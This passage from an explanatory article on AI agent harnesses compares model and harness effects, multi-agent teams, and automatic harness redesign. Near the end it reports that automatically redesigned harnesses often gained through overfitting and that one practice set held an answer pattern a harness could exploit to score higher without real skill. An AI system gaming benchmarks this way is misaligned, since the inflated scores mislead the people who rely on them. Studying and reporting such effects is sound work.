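| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 × 3 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Harness-Bench | 9 × 7 | 71% | 11% | 17% |
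| Terminal-Bench 2 | 4 × 4 | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench, 45 tasks | 4 × 4 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

The model accounts for most of the variance on three of the four benchmarks. These shares depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose, because similar models make the harness look more important. The Harness-Bench row leaves out a tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 with one harness and 25.9 with another. Including it lowers the model's share to 51% and raises the pairing share to 38%.

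A good harness rarely lifted a clearly weaker model past a stronger one. On Harness-Bench, Gemma-4-31B scored 59.6 with its best harness, while each of the eight strongest models scored at least 60 even with its worst. Those eight were closely matched, and changing the harness often changed their order.

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the harness affected token use more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the Pi harness and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. Its accuracy was 96.0% in Pi and 97.5% in mini-swe-agent.

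Public leaderboards suggest a larger role for the harness. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed SWE-bench submissions and estimated a gap of 37.6 points between the best and worst harnesses, and 47.9 points between the best and worst models. But entrants chose which combinations of model and harness to submit, and teams with better harnesses may also have worked harder on everything else.

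Even products designed for software engineering don't always beat a simple loop. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents with METR's general-purpose harnesses. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a basic loop, in which the model acts and then reads the result, in 50.7% of statistical resamples, which is a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in 14.5% of resamples, which is not a clear difference either.

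METR points out that people usually check in on these products during a task. Its tests had no user, so no one answered when GPT-5 in Codex offered further help at the end of many runs. Results elsewhere can be quite different. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code.

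### Does one model's best harness suit another?

The 45 SWE-bench tasks give the most dramatic examples of mismatches. Each score is an average over four runs.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

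Codex was the best harness for DeepSeek and Qwen and the worst for MiniMax and Kimi. Someone who tested only with Codex would conclude that Qwen was far better than Kimi, but OpenCode gives the opposite result. The best harness for a model also varies by task, since Codex was DeepSeek's worst on Terminal-Bench 2.

Some of these differences reflect broken runs more than ability. Kimi's runs in Codex on these tasks failed to end normally with a usable answer much more often than the averages for Kimi and for Codex would predict. Fixing such a fault can add many points, but it only recovers ability the model already had.

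One good harness is enough for most purposes. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested those choices on others. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed average scores by less than 0.2 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points.

### When the weaker model gains more

A harness can substantially narrow a gap if it supplies something only the weaker model lacks. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tests reasoning over very long inputs. Answering directly, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0%. With the best harness for each, they scored 68% and 38.5%, so the gap fell from 60 points to 29.5. GLM-5.3 rose from 9.5% to 42.5%.

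This is among the best evidence that harnesses can substitute for a stronger model, because the gap halved when both models used them. Presumably the harnesses let a model search the text with code instead of reading it all at once. The wrong harness can also make a model much worse at a task. In OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on finding pairs of equivalent programs fell from 44% to 0%.

### Do teams of agents help?

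Some harnesses run several copies of a model as a team of agents that divide up the work or criticise each other's answers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. A single agent had the same limit on total steps as a whole team.

Teams did best on financial analysis, where the agents could research different sources at the same time. A team with a coordinator scored 63%, and a single agent 35%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, scoring 17% to 35% against 57%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a team used much of its budget discussing the same three steps. On the real software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, all four kinds of team did slightly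 worse than a single agent, though there were only 20 tasks per combination.

Adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This suggests weaker models have more to gain from teamwork, but the threshold is only a rough guide. On one set of office tasks, a single agent scored 63%, and a team whose members talked directly to each other still did slightly better. The full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results.

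Kim and colleagues also report that agents working without cross-checking amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold under a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by mistakes. The share of tasks that failed rose only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold.

Many reports of successful teams compare them with one answer from one agent, which uses far fewer tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as a debate. For K agents over T rounds, where r is the share of a call's tokens that are output, it is

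KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

The first term counts the calls, and the second counts the tokens used to read the other agents' messages. If prompts and answers are equally long, r is 0.5, and five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 independent answers.

Whether a team of agents appears to help can depend on the baseline. In one study that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, single answers were right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote on the agents' answers before the debate 74.7%. Across nine studies, teams scored about 4 points lower on average than baselines that also drew several samples or had a matched budget. In a new experiment where both methods used the same number of tokens, debate scored 1.5 points below plain voting on MMLU-Pro.

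There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from debate when every agent sees the same prompt. The agents' messages can't contain evidence about the answer that wasn't already in the prompt. Discussion might still help a model use that evidence better, but so might more samples or longer reasoning. When agents hold different evidence, as in the financial tasks, discussion can give them new information.

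Teams of agents can also look better than a single agent when they generate more text under the same nominal budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require combining several facts. With a nominal limit of 100 thinking tokens, a sequence of agents scored 46% and a single agent 33%, but the sequence wrote almost four times as many visible words. With a limit of 1,000, the single agent scored 55% and the sequence 51%.

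### Do the gains last when the next model arrives?

On routine bug fixing, the advantage of a complex harness shrinks as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenHands, an elaborate harness, beat mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with a stronger model. On Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores also generally varied less between harnesses.

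More open-ended work can show the opposite pattern. Hu and colleagues found that only the more capable models could reliably use a complex harness when the task was to build a whole program or solve a practical problem with an existing code repository. On such tasks, a complex harness helps strong models more than weak ones, which widens the gap between them.

Researchers also added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time on the program-building tasks. The most consistent gains came from dedicated tools for reading and editing files, and from helper agents designed for the task. General-purpose helper agents and automatic shortening of the model's history sometimes lowered the score. Combining the parts raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 7.4 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 6.2.

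If a new model makes an old harness obsolete, software could design a new one automatically. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a system that edits a harness in response to a model's failures. The system raised GLM-5's score on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, from 44.4% to 85.0% with the same tools and budget. On all three benchmarks in the study, the edited harnesses also did better on tasks the system hadn't used when editing them.

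Other attempts have held up less well. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined 21 cases in which automatic redesign had clearly raised scores on the practice tasks. In 14 of them, more than half of the gain came from overfitting to those tasks or from using more compute. For one Qwen model, the original harness did better than the redesigned one when given the same compute.

One set of 35 practice questions contained a shortcut. In 21 of them, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven, and this option was always the right answer. A harness that learned to pick it would score much higher without being any better at mathematics.

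Liu expects that as models improve, they will no longer need detailed instructions and other parts of the surrounding software that compensate for their weaknesses. The software that keeps track of the work should last longer, because any model, however capable, still needs it when a task is too long to fit in its context window.
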